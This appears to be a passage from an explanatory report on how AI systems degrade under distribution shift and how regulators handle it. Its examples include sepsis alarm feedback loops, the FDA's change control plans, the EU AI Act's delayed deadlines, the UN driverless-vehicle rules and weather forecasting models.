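Crashes are too rare for this approach, so regulators are considering near misses and other early signs. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. However, the recordings are of human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in situations that look safe by these measures.

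Outcomes can also be misleading, because the model's own output affects them. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with certain signs would develop sepsis without early treatment. If an alarm leads doctors to treat all 100 early, and this prevents 30 cases, the records will show only ten. A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk at 10% and might stop raising the alarm, and the risk would then return to 40%. Testing only the patients the model flags creates a different bias, because the records will count many missed cases as healthy.

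To limit both problems, a hospital can record what treatment followed each alarm and have clinicians examine a random sample of patients who did not trigger one. It should also repeat its local validation whenever something important changes, such as a scanner, a coding system or the model itself. It can first run a new version of the model silently on live cases while clinicians keep using the old one, and compare the two before anyone acts on the new version's output. It can go back to the old version if necessary.

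### Official requirements in late 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer may be able to get updates to an AI medical device approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

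Such a plan could cover retraining on images from new scanners, for example. But it deals with changes to the device, and distribution shift can make an unchanged device perform worse. The agency turned to that problem in September 2025, when it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect when it declines. The request imposes no duties on manufacturers.

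The EU's AI Act will impose such duties on high-risk systems, but later than planned. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article sets no numerical thresholds. The law that delayed these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In the Act as adopted, many medical devices belong to the second group, and weather forecasting is not listed as a high-risk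 use.

A UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report performance after deployment. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says that the manufacturer proves this with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. Two manufacturers could therefore test for snow very differently and both comply.

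The rules take two legal forms, and neither was automatically binding everywhere by December 2026. The version used for vehicle approvals, Regulation 185, cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that decides not to do so must give its reasons in writing.

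Several questions relevant to distribution shift were still open in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom asked what a car should do and record after leaving its operational design domain. Japan proposed a review of driving systems that use a single AI model from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a model failed. The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage their data, models and updates, which would avoid a new approval for every update.

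The United States voted for the global rules but has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026. It is also replacing its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* is open for comment for a year. For now, federal oversight of driving performance depends heavily on what happens after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and the end of 2025 they reported 517 that involved automated driving systems and 787 that involved driver assistance. These counts can't be converted to crash rates without mileage. By July 2026, the reports and the follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

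Weather services generally decide for themselves when a learned model is ready. ECMWF ran its learned model, AIFS, experimentally from 2023 and made it operational in February 2025, alongside its physics-based system. Such trials are unusually informative because forecasts can be checked within days and do not change the weather they predict. But even a year-long trial may include few record-breaking events.
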